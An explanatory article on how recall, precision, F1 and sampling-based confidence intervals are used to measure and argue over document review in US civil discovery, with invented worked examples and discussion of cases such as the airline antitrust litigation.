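# Recall and precision in legal discovery: how accuracy is measured and how much is enough

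## What do recall and precision measure in a lawsuit?

Recall is the share of the relevant documents that a search finds, and precision is the share of the documents it finds that are relevant. Scientists in information retrieval, the study of how to find things in large collections, devised both measures to compare search methods. Lawyers adopted them because in a civil lawsuit one side must search its own files on the other's behalf, often including millions of emails, and the two sides then argue over whether it found enough.

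In the stage of a lawsuit called discovery, a party may send its opponent written requests for documents, such as all emails about a certain failed valve between two dates. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure set out this process for civil cases in the US district courts. The side that asks is the requesting party, and the side that searches its own files and hands over what it finds is the producing party. In most large cases each side does both.

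*Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) describes an inherent asymmetry in discovery. The requesting party drafts its request without having seen the files, while the producing party has the files but must search them for its opponent's benefit. To narrow the gap, the rules require the parties to meet early in the case and agree on a discovery plan. If they cannot agree on how to search, a judge may have to decide.

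A document is *responsive* if it falls within a proper request, and the producing party must hand it over unless a legal privilege protects it. The most common privileges cover communications between lawyer and client and the lawyers' own preparatory work. The producing party withholds privileged documents and normally lists them in a log. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, reserve "relevant" for documents that bear on the subject of the dispute, though many lawyers use "relevant" and "responsive" interchangeably.

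A document does not have to be important to be responsive. A lunch invitation that mentions the valve can be responsive, just like the engineer's warning about it, and every count of responsive documents in this field, including every recall figure, weights the two equally. Some other countries use a narrower test. In England and Wales, the duty to disclose centres on documents that a party relies on or that help or harm somebody's case. Oard and Webber observe that the broad American test emphasises recall, while the narrower one arguably emphasises precision.

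### Why review costs so much

Someone has to decide which documents are responsive, either by reviewing each one or by using some shortcut. When business records were on paper, secretaries filed letters in labelled folders, and a lawyer could often go straight to the right folder. Email and chat messages are spread across phones, laptops and servers in no useful order, and people now write down much that they once would have said aloud. Grossman and Cormack consider reading all of even one employee's email typically infeasible.

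The cost of manual review depends on how fast people read. In 2006, assessors at the Text REtrieval Conference, a series of search experiments run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reviewed between 12 and 68 documents an hour depending on the topic, and about 25 on average. Oard and Webber, who collected these figures, also quote a practitioner's estimate that the industry norm is 50 to 60 an hour. Even at 50 an hour, a million documents take 20,000 hours to review, or a year's work for ten lawyers. One review of 1.6 million documents, for both responsiveness and privilege, took 225 attorneys.

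Public figures on the cost of discovery are scarce. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) cites one from *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems*, a federal case in Kansas, where handling 322,524 documents from end to end cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each. (Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, a company that sells review software.) It also cites a 2012 survey by the RAND Institute for Civil Justice, which put review at roughly 73% of the cost of a production, converting the data into a form that review software can use at 19%, and collecting it at 8%. So a party that wants to spend less on discovery will first look for ways to read fewer documents, and the fewer it reads, the more it needs some way to know what it missed.

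### What the rules ask of the two sides

Rule 1 of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* gives the purpose of the whole code, which is to secure "the just, speedy, and inexpensive determination of every action and proceeding". These aims can conflict when a case involves searching for documents. A judgement reached without the decisive email may be unjust, but a search that takes three years and several million dollars to find it is neither speedy nor inexpensive. Since 2015 the rule has made the parties as well as the judge responsible for pursuing these aims, though the rule-makers' note to that amendment, published by the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, adds that the change creates no new source of sanctions.

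Rule 26(b)(1) fixes how far discovery reaches. In the text that the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* reprints, a party may obtain any unprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and "proportional to the needs of the case". Proportionality turns on six considerations:

- the importance of the issues at stake;
- the amount of money in dispute;
- which side has better access to the information;
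- the parties' resources;
- how much the discovery would help to resolve the issues;
- whether its burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit.

Much of this language predates 2015, but it used to be in a separate subsection on the limits a court could impose on discovery. The 2015 amendment moved it into the definition of scope, as the Federal Judicial Center's marked-up version shows. A document can therefore be relevant and still lie outside what the other side is entitled to, if finding it would cost more than it is worth. Further amendments to Rule 26 took effect on December 1, 2025, according to the U.S. Courts, but did not change the wording on scope.

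Rule 26(g) requires an attorney of record to sign the disclosures that each party must make unprompted, at the start of the case and again before trial, and every response to the other side's discovery requests. By signing a disclosure, the lawyer certifies that it is "complete and correct" to the best of their knowledge "formed after a reasonable inquiry". By signing a response, the lawyer certifies, to the same standard of knowledge, that it is consistent with the rules, serves no improper purpose such as delay, and is neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome. The wording for responses does not include "complete". If a lawyer signs in breach of the rule without substantial justification, the court must impose a sanction.

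A lawyer who signs for a document production vouches for a reasonable effort. Under Rule 26(e), a party that later learns its response was materially incomplete must correct it, unless the other side already has the missing information. Oard and Webber note that a court can also penalise a party for burying the responsive documents in a mass of others. None of these provisions specifies a percentage, so courts have had to work out what a reasonable search implies for recall.

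### Counting what the review found and missed

An invented case can make "a reasonable search" measurable. A producing party gathers 1,000,000 documents, of which 20,000 are responsive. Its review, by whatever method, selects 27,000 documents as responsive and sets aside the other 973,000. Only 16,000 of the 27,000 are actually responsive. Every document falls into one of four cells, marked A to D.

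| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selected** | A: 16,000 (found) | B: 11,000 (wrongly selected) | 27,000 |
| **Discarded** | C: 4,000 (missed) | D: 969,000 (rightly discarded) | 973,000 |
| **Total** | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The usual measures are all ratios of these cells.

| Measure | What it is | Formula | In this collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of all responsive documents that the review found | A / (A + C) | 16,000 / 20,000 = 80% |
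| Precision | share of the selected documents that are responsive | A / (A + B) | 16,000 / 27,000 = 59% |
| Richness | share of the whole collection that is responsive | (A + C) / (A + B + C + D) | 20,000 / 1,000,000 = 2% |
| Elusion | share of the discard set that is responsive | C / (C + D) | 4,000 / 973,000 = 0.4% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of recall and precision | 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision) | 68% |

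Richness, also called prevalence, describes the collection before anyone has searched it. The other four describe the review. Recall divides the 16,000 relevant documents the review found by all the relevant documents in the collection, while precision divides them by all the documents the review selected. Elusion concerns only the discard set, the documents that will not be handed over and that, in most modern reviews, nobody has read.

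In a real case, no one can fill in this table exactly. The party knows how many documents it selected, and if lawyers read those, it has a fair idea of A and B. But C and D count documents in the discard set, and measuring them exactly would require the reading that the method was supposed to avoid, so parties estimate them from random samples. All four counts also depend on the assumption that every document is either responsive or not, with a correct answer in each case. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, call this a "convenient fiction", since competent lawyers disagree about particular documents.

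The harm done by the 11,000 wrongly selected documents depends on what happens next. If software selected the 27,000 documents for lawyers to read, 59% precision means that about four in ten are irrelevant. Reading those wastes the lawyers' time, but they can remove most of them before handing over the rest. If the party hands over the selection unread, the requesting party must pay to review the 11,000 irrelevant documents, and the producing party has given an opponent thousands of documents it had no duty to disclose.

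Recall can mislead in a similar way, depending on which documents its denominator counts. Reviews often run in stages, with one method narrowing the collection before the next begins, and a party can calculate recall for just one stage. Suppose that in the invented case a keyword filter first discarded 5,000 of the 20,000 responsive documents, and software then found 12,000 of the remaining 15,000. The software's recall is 80%, but the recall of the whole review is 12,000 out of 20,000, or 60%. Grossman and Cormack call the second figure *end-to-end recall*, and the formula above gives it when A + C counts every responsive document in the collection. Even end-to-end recall leaves out documents the party never collected, such as messages on a phone that nobody copied.

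### Why plain accuracy will not do

The share of decisions that were right is a poor measure of a document review when few of the documents are responsive. Here that share is cells A and D together, 985,000 out of 1,000,000, or 98.5%. A party that discarded the whole collection unread would have scored 98%, because it would have been right about all 980,000 documents that were not responsive, even though it found none of the 20,000 that were.

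The Stanford NLP Group explains in its textbook on information retrieval that the field avoids accuracy because well over 99% of the material in most searches is irrelevant, so a system can look excellent by rejecting everything. Accuracy can also mislead when a system does select documents. Suppose a second review of the same collection selects 11,000 documents, of which 8,000 are responsive. It wrongly selects 3,000 and misses 12,000, for a total of 15,000 mistakes. The first review also made 15,000 mistakes, wrongly selecting 11,000 documents and missing 4,000. Both are 98.5% accurate, but the first found twice as many responsive documents. Bill Dimm, in an article on measuring e-discovery software, notes that an algorithm with 98.2% accuracy might need ten times as much document review to reach 75% recall as one with 98.6% accuracy.

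F1 fixes part of this problem by ignoring cell D, the huge number of correctly discarded documents. As a harmonic mean, it also stays close to the smaller of recall and precision. A party that handed over the entire collection might have 100% recall and 2% precision, which gives an ordinary average of 51% but an F1 of about 4%. F1 is useful for comparing two systems on the same task. It is less useful for judging a production because it gives recall and precision equal weight, and they seldom matter equally in a lawsuit. The requesting party may never learn that a missed document existed, whereas a surplus document takes somebody only a minute or two to read. The textbook similarly notes that paralegals want recall as high as they can get it and will tolerate fairly low precision.

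### How a review arrives at its selection

Recall and precision apply to any method that ends by sorting a collection into two groups, whether people, software or both do the sorting. Five methods account for most document review, and many cases combine them.

**Linear review** is the oldest method. First-pass reviewers, often lawyers on short contracts, read the documents one after another and mark each as responsive or not, following written instructions about what the requests cover. They may also flag privileged or especially significant documents. They work on a review platform, a program that displays each document and records the decision about it. A more senior lawyer rereads part of each reviewer's work, commonly 5% to 15% according to Ahmadia and colleagues, and corrects misunderstandings. Reviewers pass difficult documents to more senior lawyers. The platform speeds up the display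 of documents but doesn't judge them, so the labour grows in proportion to the size of the collection.

**Keyword search** narrows the set of documents before anyone reads them. Lawyers write a query using words they expect responsive documents to contain, joined by AND, OR and NOT. A query can also require words to appear near each other, such as "valve" within ten words of "leak" or "crack". Reviewers get the documents that match, and the party presumes the rest are non-responsive and usually leaves them unread. Because the search matches only words, this query would miss an engineer's note that "the part is weeping again" but might return an irrelevant plumber's invoice. The two sides often negotiate the search terms and exchange hit reports, which show how many times each term occurs in the collection. These reports don't show how many hits are responsive or how many responsive documents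 have no hits, so they can't be used to calculate precision or recall.

The remaining methods are called technology-assisted review, or TAR, in which software trained or instructed by people ranks or classifies the documents. The terminology is inconsistent. In *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology Assisted Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2013) list "predictive coding" and "computer-assisted review" among several labels for the same thing, and complain that people use terms such as "seed set" with more than one meaning.

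**Train-then-classify TAR**, which vendors sell as TAR 1.0, has two phases. In the first, lawyers label a training set of documents, and a machine-learning program learns which features of the language go with a responsive label. The lawyers also label a control set, which the program never trains on. Comparing the program's predictions for the control set with the lawyers' labels gives estimates of its recall and precision. If the results fall short, the lawyers label more training documents and repeat the test until further training makes no appreciable difference. In the second phase, the model scores every document in the collection without further training, the party picks a cut-off score, and reviewers read the documents above it. The documents below it become the discard set. The party can move the cut-off to select more or fewer documents without retraining the model.

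**Continuous active learning**, known commercially as TAR 2.0, has no separate training phase. The model learns from each decision reviewers make and keeps re-ranking the unread documents, typically on a scale of 1 to 100, so that reviewers see those most likely to be responsive first. Some teams have reviewers read the documents with the least certain predictions instead, hoping to train the model faster. The team doesn't choose a cut-off score in advance. It ends the review when it decides that too few responsive documents are still turning up, and the remaining unread documents go into the discard set. The decision to stop therefore determines recall, and parties argue about when to stop much as users of the two-phase method argue about where to set the cut-off score.

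**Generative AI review** replaces the trained classifier with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A lawyer writes a prompt describing in plain language what the requests cover, and the model labels each document against that description. Ahmadia and colleagues treat this as a form of TAR 1.0 because the first commercial products kept the same two-phase routine. The lawyer first tests the prompt on a control set, which reviewers also label without seeing the model's answers. The lawyer then rewrites the prompt wherever the labels differ, until they agree closely enough to run it on the remaining documents. The lawyer's judgement goes into the wording of the prompt instead of the hundreds or thousands of labelled examples that older methods use. If the description leaves out a nickname that the engineers used for the valve, the lawyer can add it in one line and run the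 model again.

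## Why does finding more of the right documents mean taking more of the wrong ones?

After software ranks the documents, the producing party sets a cut-off for how far down the list to select. Lowering the cut-off never removes a responsive document, so recall can only rise or stay the same. But documents further down the list are less often responsive, so each step down adds a larger share of irrelevant ones.

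The table below shows the results of five cut-offs on the collection of 1,000,000 documents, 20,000 of them responsive. All the figures are made up to show the usual pattern, and the second row is the review from the previous section.

| Documents selected | Responsive documents found | Recall | Precision | Marginal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 14,000 | 70% | 70% | 70% (14,000 of the first 20,000) |
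| 27,000 | 16,000 | 80% | 59% | 29% (2,000 of the next 7,000) |
| 50,000 | 18,000 | 90% | 36% | 9% (2,000 of the next 23,000) |
| 100,000 | 19,000 | 95% | 19% | 2% (1,000 of the next 50,000) |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 100% | 2% | 0.1% (1,000 of the last 900,000) |

*Marginal precision* is the share of documents added in the latest step that are responsive. It is a better guide than overall precision to whether a party should continue. At 50,000 documents, overall precision is as high as 36% mostly because responsive documents are concentrated at the top of the list. Among the last 23,000 documents, a reader would go through between 11 and 12 to find each responsive one. That number rises to 50 in the next band and 900 in the rest of the collection.

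The ranking can still be working when marginal precision is low, because few responsive documents are left to find. After the first 50,000 documents, the other 950,000 contain only 2,000 responsive ones, or about 0.2%. The next band on the list is ten times as rich in responsive documents as a random draw from those 950,000.

### Reading the gain curve

A *gain curve* plots the same information, with the number of documents selected along the bottom and the number of responsive documents found up the side. In this example, it climbs steeply to 14,000 responsive documents at 20,000 selected, then rises more slowly. Beyond 100,000 it is almost flat, and selecting the remaining 900,000 documents finds the last 1,000 responsive ones.

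On this plot, the marginal precision at any point is the slope of the curve there, and the overall precision is the slope of a straight line from the origin to that point. As the curve flattens, the line becomes less steep and overall precision falls.

Two limiting cases help in judging a real curve. If a ranking put every responsive document first, the curve would rise by one for each document selected until it reached 20,000, then stay flat. If the software picked documents at random, the curve would be a straight line to the far corner, gaining two responsive documents per hundred selected. Buckland and Gey (1994), in *The Relationship between Recall and Precision*, argue that the curve for any worthwhile system should fall between these two. When they plotted 52 queries run on a standard test collection, every curve fell between them.

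In the first row of the table, recall and precision are both 70%. They must be equal there because the party selected 20,000 documents and 20,000 are responsive, so each is 14,000 hits divided by 20,000. This is the *recall-precision crossover*. Precision is higher than recall to the left of it and lower to the right. At the crossover, the review misses as many responsive documents as it wrongly selects unresponsive ones, here 6,000 of each. Stanford NLP's textbook chapter *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* calls it the break-even point and questions whether it deserves special interest. That doubt seems justified in a lawsuit, because the two kinds of mistake harm different people to different degrees.

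Reviewers who use continuous active learning trace the gain curve as they work. If 90 of the last 1,000 documents they read were responsive, the slope is currently about 9%. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, suggest using the slope to judge whether further review is proportionate. They also describe a variant called S-CAL, which trains on a sample of documents and estimates the whole curve in advance, so that a party can look for the point of diminishing returns before it commits to a cut-off. (S-CAL is their own method, and they hold the trademark on "Continuous Active Learning".)

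Some generative AI tools offer far fewer cut-offs to choose from. Relativity's aiR sorts documents into a few categories, such as "responsive" and "marginal", instead of ranking them finely. In the 2026 data that Cormack and Grossman analysed, this left two workable cut-offs, a strict one that included only the firmer categories and a liberal one that added the marginal documents. They found no principled way to choose between the two.

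Courts have also looked to the shape of the curve. Ahmadia and colleagues quote *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), the first decision to approve machine learning for document review. The court thought it unlikely that a judge could approve a stopping point before the parties had trained the software and checked its results, because only then could anyone see "a clear drop off from highly relevant to marginally relevant" documents. The advice about timing is sound, but many curves have no clear drop. In the table, marginal precision goes from 70% to 29% to 9% to 2%, and a reasonable lawyer could call any of those steps the drop. Judging by eye is also unreliable, because the same curve appears to have a sharp corner when the bottom axis covers the whole collection and a gentle bend when it covers only the first 100,000 documents.

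### Why the rate falls

The documents at the top of the list are the easy ones, such as emails in which engineers discuss the failed valve by name. Further down are emails that mention it in passing, and then messages that describe it in words the software associates with something else. Those last messages look much like irrelevant documents, so the software can't retrieve them without retrieving irrelevant ones too.

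There is also an arithmetical reason, which holds for any software. Buckland and Gey write precision as recall times richness, divided by the share of the collection selected. For a selection of 27,000 documents, that gives 80% × 2% / 2.7%, or 59%. A party that doubles its selection must also double its recall to keep the same precision. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so once a review has found more than half of the responsive documents, doubling the selection must lower precision, even with a perfect ranking.

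Below that level, a trade-off is likely but not certain, because new documents lower precision only if they contain a smaller share of relevant ones than the documents already selected. Gordon and Kochen (1989), in *Recall‐precision trade‐off*, derived the effect from the falling rate at which a search turns up relevant documents. Buckland and Gey later showed that the trade-off is unavoidable whenever a system consistently does better than chance. Choosing at random gives no trade-off, because precision stays around 2% throughout. A system that beats chance starts with higher precision, but its precision must fall to 2% by the time it has selected everything.

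Over short stretches, recall and precision can rise together. The Stanford chapter describes the curve of precision against recall as saw-toothed, because each relevant document down the list raises both measures, while each irrelevant one lowers precision and leaves recall unchanged. Both can also rise on a larger scale when a party changes its search. Suppose a keyword search returns 10,000 documents, including 5,000 of the 20,000 responsive documents in the collection, and a lawyer then learns that the engineers described the leaking valve as "weeping". Adding that word brings in 500 more documents, 400 of them responsive. Recall goes from 25% to 27% and precision from 50% to just over 51%, because a larger share of the new documents is responsive than of the original ones.

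### A better ranking and a different cut-off

In the keyword example, both measures improved because the lawyer changed the search itself. Moving the cut-off on an existing list only picks another point on the same gain curve, so a party that wants more recall without losing precision needs a better list. That might come from clearer instructions, more consistent labels or a stronger model.

Suppose a second program ranks the same invented collection and finds 18,000 responsive documents in its first 27,000, where the first program found 16,000. The second program has 90% recall and 67% precision, compared with 80% and 59% for the first. If it is also ahead at every other cut-off, its whole curve lies above the first one, and the party should prefer it however it weighs recall against precision. The party still has to choose where to stop, because the second program's precision also falls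 as its recall rises.

You can't tell from one pair of recall and precision figures whether a system ranks documents better than another or just uses a different cut-off. If one vendor reports 70% recall with 70% precision and another reports 90% recall with 36% precision, their software might be identical, since both results are in the table above. Cormack and Grossman raise this objection, among others, to a widely reported 2026 comparison of a generative AI tool with an older classifier. One remedy is to compare systems at the same level of recall. For systems that stopped at different levels, *Information Retrieval Performance Measurement Using Extrapolated Precision* (Clustify, 2016), a talk from a review software vendor, proposes a method for projecting a single result to a different recall level.

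Searching in two stages can also improve both measures. Buckland and Gey recommend a broad first search for high recall, then a more careful search of the results to raise precision. Document review often works this way, but each stage loses some responsive documents. Grossman and Cormack, in their 2020 chapter on vetting these tools, expect a competent reviewer to recognise at most about 70% of the responsive documents. If reviewers did that well on the 18,000 responsive documents in the 50,000-document selection, they would identify 12,600, and end-to-end recall would be 63%. This is a reason to set a generous cut-off at every stage but the last. Grossman and Cormack accordingly advise choosing very broad terms when a party must filter by keyword before using the software, because software can reject irrelevant documents far more cheaply than people can.

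### The choice built into F1

Choosing the cut-off with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, seems neutral. In the invented collection, F1 is 70% at 20,000 documents, 68% at 27,000, 51% at 50,000 and 32% at 100,000. A party following this rule would stop at around 20,000 and miss 6,000 responsive documents.

That answer follows from the formula for F1, which is twice the number of responsive documents found, divided by the number selected plus the number of responsive documents in the collection. Selecting one more document, with a chance p of being responsive, adds 2p on average to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, if the software's scores are true probabilities, the cut-off that maximises F1 is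 half the best F1 the system can reach. With a best F1 of about 70%, the party maximises F1 by stopping when a document's chance of being responsive falls below 35%, and the next 7,000 documents in the table average only 29%.

This rule does not account for the harm done by missing a document. Lipton and colleagues contrast it with ordinary cost-based decisions, in which the threshold depends only on how bad each kind of mistake is. A party that considered missing a responsive document twenty times worse than selecting an irrelevant one would continue until fewer than about one in 21 of the next documents were responsive. In the table, that happens at around 50,000 documents.

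The cutoff that maximizes F1 depends on how well the system ranks documents. If the best possible F1 is 90%, the cutoff is a 45% chance of being responsive, but if the best is 40%, the cutoff is 20%. The better system therefore rejects a document with a 30% chance and the worse one accepts it, though the document is worth the same to the requesting party. Lipton and colleagues show that a system that cannot tell documents apart gets its best expected F1 by selecting the entire collection.

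Some versions of the measure weight recall and precision unequally. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, points out that equal weighting is only the common default, and regards the measure as unsuitable for most purposes anyway. The next table shows scores for the same four cut-offs under three sets of weights, with the highest score in each column in bold.

| Documents selected | Equal weights (F1) | Recall weighted 4 to 1 | Recall weighted 9 to 1 |
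|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | **70%** | 70% | 70% |
| 27,000 | 68% | **75%** | 77% |
| 50,000 | 51% | 69% | **78%** |
| 100,000 | 32% | 53% | 68% |

Each set of weights leads to a different cut-off, and data about the software cannot settle which set is right. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) says that the weights come from external considerations. In US federal litigation, those are the proportionality considerations in Rule 26(b)(1). Ahmadia and colleagues tie the targets for recall and precision to the stakes and the consequences of missing or over-producing documents. A producing party that relies on the best F1 has given recall and precision equal weight without explaining why, and it leaves the judge and the other side only a formula to examine. It would do better to show them the rows of the first table and argue for one.

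### Who bears the cost of low precision

If reviewers check every selected document, raising recall from 80% to 90% in the invented case means reading 23,000 more documents to find 2,000 more relevant ones. At 50 documents an hour, the producing party must spend another 460 hours on review. The requesting party experiences this mainly as delay, so it has a strong incentive to ask for a lower cut-off, which the producing party has good reason to resist.

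If the software's label is final, the producing party has less reason to keep the cut-off high, because lowering it adds little to its own costs. If it produced 50,000 documents, the requesting party would receive 32,000 irrelevant ones, and if it produced 100,000, the requesting party would receive 81,000. A party that wanted to slow its opponent down could do so and still report excellent recall.

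The producing party also takes a risk by handing over documents unread. Irrelevant emails may contain employees' medical details, trade secrets or material that would interest a different plaintiff. They may also include advice from the company's lawyers. The party will therefore usually want to screen the selection for privilege, and a larger selection takes more screening. A court can order under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d) that disclosing a privileged document in the case does not waive the privilege, but the opponent may already have read it.

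For these reasons, Cormack and Grossman argue that nobody can call one production better than another without considering the burden and risk to each side. At 36% precision, the irrelevant documents might be a minor expense for a producing party whose reviewers remove them, but a serious problem for a requesting party that receives them all a few weeks before it has to question witnesses.

### The airline case

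Something similar happened in the case *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (2018), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Buyers of domestic air tickets sued four large airlines, alleging a conspiracy to restrain trade. Southwest and American settled, while Delta and United continued to litigate. United used technology-assisted review to select documents and relied on the software's selection for its production.

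The two sides had negotiated a written protocol for United's software. United would reach an estimated recall of at least 75% and would try for more if it could do so with "a reasonable level of precision" and reasonable extra training. On April 27, 2018, one business day before the production deadline, United reported an estimated recall of 85% and precision of 58% from its control set. As the protocol required, it also gave the plaintiffs the raw counts from a separate validation sample. From those counts, the plaintiffs calculated a recall of 97.4% and a precision of only 16.7%.

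United produced more than 3.5 million documents, of which about 600,000 were responsive. If the reported figures had been right, it would have produced about 900,000 documents and found about 76,000 fewer responsive ones. The extra 2.6 million documents therefore had a marginal precision of about 3%.

United did not explain the discrepancy until late July, when, after weeks of correspondence, it said that it had misreported the control-set figures and that the correct ones agreed with the validation sample. By then the plaintiffs had 70 lawyers reviewing the defendants' combined production of about 6 million documents, roughly twice what they had planned for. They considered using their own software to filter out the millions of non-responsive documents but concluded that it was unlikely to work. Unless they made United start again, they had to review everything, so they asked for six more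 months.

United replied that the plaintiffs "got what they bargained for" because they had pressed for high recall and approved a proposed 85% without asking what precision to expect. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly rejected this because the protocol itself mentioned precision. She granted the six-month extension and warned that she would consider no more. She had to decide whether the plaintiffs could have foreseen the problem and had acted diligently. She did not decide whether 16.7% was an acceptable precision, which she called irrelevant to the motion, or whether United had "dumped" documents on its opponents, as they alleged. The opinion is therefore weak authority for any minimum level of precision, though it does show a court treating unexpectedly low precision as a good reason to move a deadline.

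The protocol set a minimum for recall but only loosely limited how far precision could fall, and United's recall finished 22 points above the minimum. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) found that such overshooting, which researchers have often regarded as harmless or even desirable, is a major source of excess cost in reviews that learn and select in a single continuous phase. In almost all the scenarios studied, spending more on sampling in order to stop closer to the target reduced the total cost. Lewis had given a declaration in the airline case, as had Grossman, whose declarations supported the plaintiffs.

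## How can recall be estimated when nobody has read the whole collection?

Precision is easy to estimate because the producing party knows which documents its review selected. In the invented case, it can draw 400 of the 27,000 selected documents at random and have a lawyer read them, which takes one day at 50 documents an hour. If 237 are responsive, precision is about 59%, give or take five percentage points.

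Recall is harder to estimate because its denominator includes the 4,000 responsive documents in the discard set. Nobody can draw a random sample of all the responsive documents without a list of them.

Estimating only the denominator of recall from a random sample can still leave a wide margin of error. Suppose lawyers have read all 27,000 selected documents and confirmed that 16,000 are responsive. They then read 2,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection of a million and find 40 responsive ones, or 2%. That suggests the collection holds 20,000 responsive documents, so recall seems to be 80%. But another sample could easily have contained 30 or 50, and a reasonable range for the true richness is 1.4% to 2.7%. The collection could therefore hold between about 14,300 and 27,100 responsive documents, which puts recall between 59% and an impossible 112%.

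Some practitioners have proposed estimating recall from two separate samples of 385 documents each, one to estimate the number of relevant documents found and the other to estimate the total number of relevant documents. Dividing one estimate by the other can give a result far more uncertain than either. Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* cites a simulation by Grossman and Cormack in which such estimates missed the true recall by 25 percentage points or more when 1% of the documents were relevant.

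### Reading a random sample of everything

The *direct method* estimates both the numerator and the denominator of recall from a single sample. The party draws a *simple random sample* from the full collection, in which every document has the same chance of selection. Lawyers judge whether each sampled document is responsive. The party then counts how many of the responsive ones its review had found.

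In the invented collection, a sample of 2,000 documents contains about 40 responsive ones. If the review found 32 of those, estimated recall is 32 / 40, or 80%. The number of responsive documents still varies from sample to sample, but a sample with 50 of them will usually contain more found documents as well as more missed ones, so the ratio varies much less than the count.

The party has to define "the full collection" before drawing a sample. A sample drawn after a keyword filter, for instance, cannot give end-to-end recall, because it leaves out the documents the filter removed. *Statistical Sampling Applied to Electronic Discovery* (Levine, 2015), a guide from the industry group EDRM, warns that removing duplicates can also change richness, the share of documents that are responsive. A collection of 500,000 documents with 100,000 responsive ones has a richness of 20%. If removing duplicates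 leaves 100,000 documents, 50,000 of them responsive, richness rises to 50%, though the collection contains the same information. The count also depends on whether an email with three attachments is treated as one document or four. Both sides need to know which definition a recall figure uses.

The people who judge the sample should not know what the review decided about each document. A lawyer who sees that the software rejected a borderline email may be inclined to agree, and each such agreement lowers the count of missed documents. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a blind first pass, then a second pass in which the lawyers see the original decisions, reconsider only the conflicts, and log every change. The second pass can correct real mistakes, but it can also reintroduce the bias. If the lawyers reclassified three of the eight missed documents as non-responsive, estimated recall would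 rise from 80% to 86% (32 of 37). The log lets an opponent see how much these changes affected the result.

### How far the estimate could be off

Because the sample contained only 40 responsive documents, a different sample of 2,000 might have shown the review finding 29 or 35 out of 40 instead of 32. A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range. For 32 out of 40, the usual "exact" version, called the Clopper-Pearson interval, runs from about 64% to 91%. If recall were at the lower end, the review would find 32 or more of the 40 only 2.5% of the time, and if recall were at the upper end, it would find 32 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

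In the conventional theory, the recall of a finished review is a fixed number that either lies between 64% and 91% or doesn't. The 95% describes the procedure used to calculate that range, as Webber (2012) explains in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*. If a thousand teams each drew their own 2,000 documents and calculated an interval this way, at least 950 of them, on average, would get a range that included the true recall. A team whose sample showed 25 found out of 40 would calculate a range of about 46% to 77%, which would be wrong if the review's true recall was 80%. Many people instead read the 95% as the probability that recall lies between 64% and 91%, and the glossary that Ahmadia and colleagues append to their article defines the term roughly that way.

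A 95% confidence interval can mislead when a party draws several samples and reports only the best one. Suppose true recall is 70%. A sample with 40 responsive documents has about an 11% chance of showing recall of 80% or better. A party that draws three such samples has about a 30% chance of getting at least one that good, and if it reports only that one, its method no longer produces intervals that contain the true recall 95% of the time. Levine therefore tells parties to disclose every sample they took. Checking one sample repeatedly during a review, and stopping when the estimate first looks good enough, biases the result in a similar way.

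The interval also covers only the luck of the draw and leaves out mistakes by the lawyers who judged the sample.

Several formulas produce confidence intervals, and their results can differ noticeably on small samples. The simplest, the Wald interval, adds and subtracts the same margin from the estimate. The Wilson interval allows the margins above and below the estimate to differ. Webber compared these two and a third formula on samples of 20 items, across the whole range of possible true proportions.

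| Method | 95% interval for 32 found out of 40 | Average share of intervals that captured the truth, samples of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 68% to 92% | 85.1% |
| Wilson | 65% to 90% | 95.3% |
| Clopper-Pearson ("exact") | 64% to 91% | 97.7% |

The Wald interval is least reliable when the true proportion is close to 0% or 100%, and a good review has high recall. Under Levine's rule, the interval is safe to use if the sample contains more than 36 responsive documents when recall is 80%, or more than 171 when it is 95%. The exact interval, by contrast, is usually a little wider than necessary, so a producing party that reports it can't fairly be accused of overstating its certainty.

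### Why 385 documents are not enough

Lawyers often say that a random sample of 385 documents is enough to estimate recall to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. That sample size comes from a short calculation and is correct for some purposes.

Suppose the sample contains m responsive documents and true recall is p. The number that the review found follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a weighted coin. The share found has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) / m). For a reasonably large sample, about 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true value, so the margin of error E is

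E = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / m)

Solving for the sample size gives

m = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

Nobody knows p before sampling, so the cautious choice is to assume 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest. With a margin of error E of 5 percentage points, m = 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 384.16, which rounds up to 385.

In this formula, m is the number of responsive documents in the sample, because recall is a proportion of responsive documents only. At 2% richness, a party must read about 385 / 0.02, or 19,250, documents to find 385 responsive ones, which takes 385 hours at 50 documents an hour. Reading all 27,000 documents that the review selected would take 540 hours.

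A party that expects recall of around 80% can use that figure instead of 50%. Then m = 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, which rounds up to 246, and the sample falls to 12,300 documents.

| Margin of error | Responsive documents needed, assuming 50% recall | Documents to read at 2% richness | Responsive documents needed, assuming 80% recall | Documents to read at 2% richness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 4,850 | 62 | 3,100 |
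| ±5 points | 385 | 19,250 | 246 | 12,300 |
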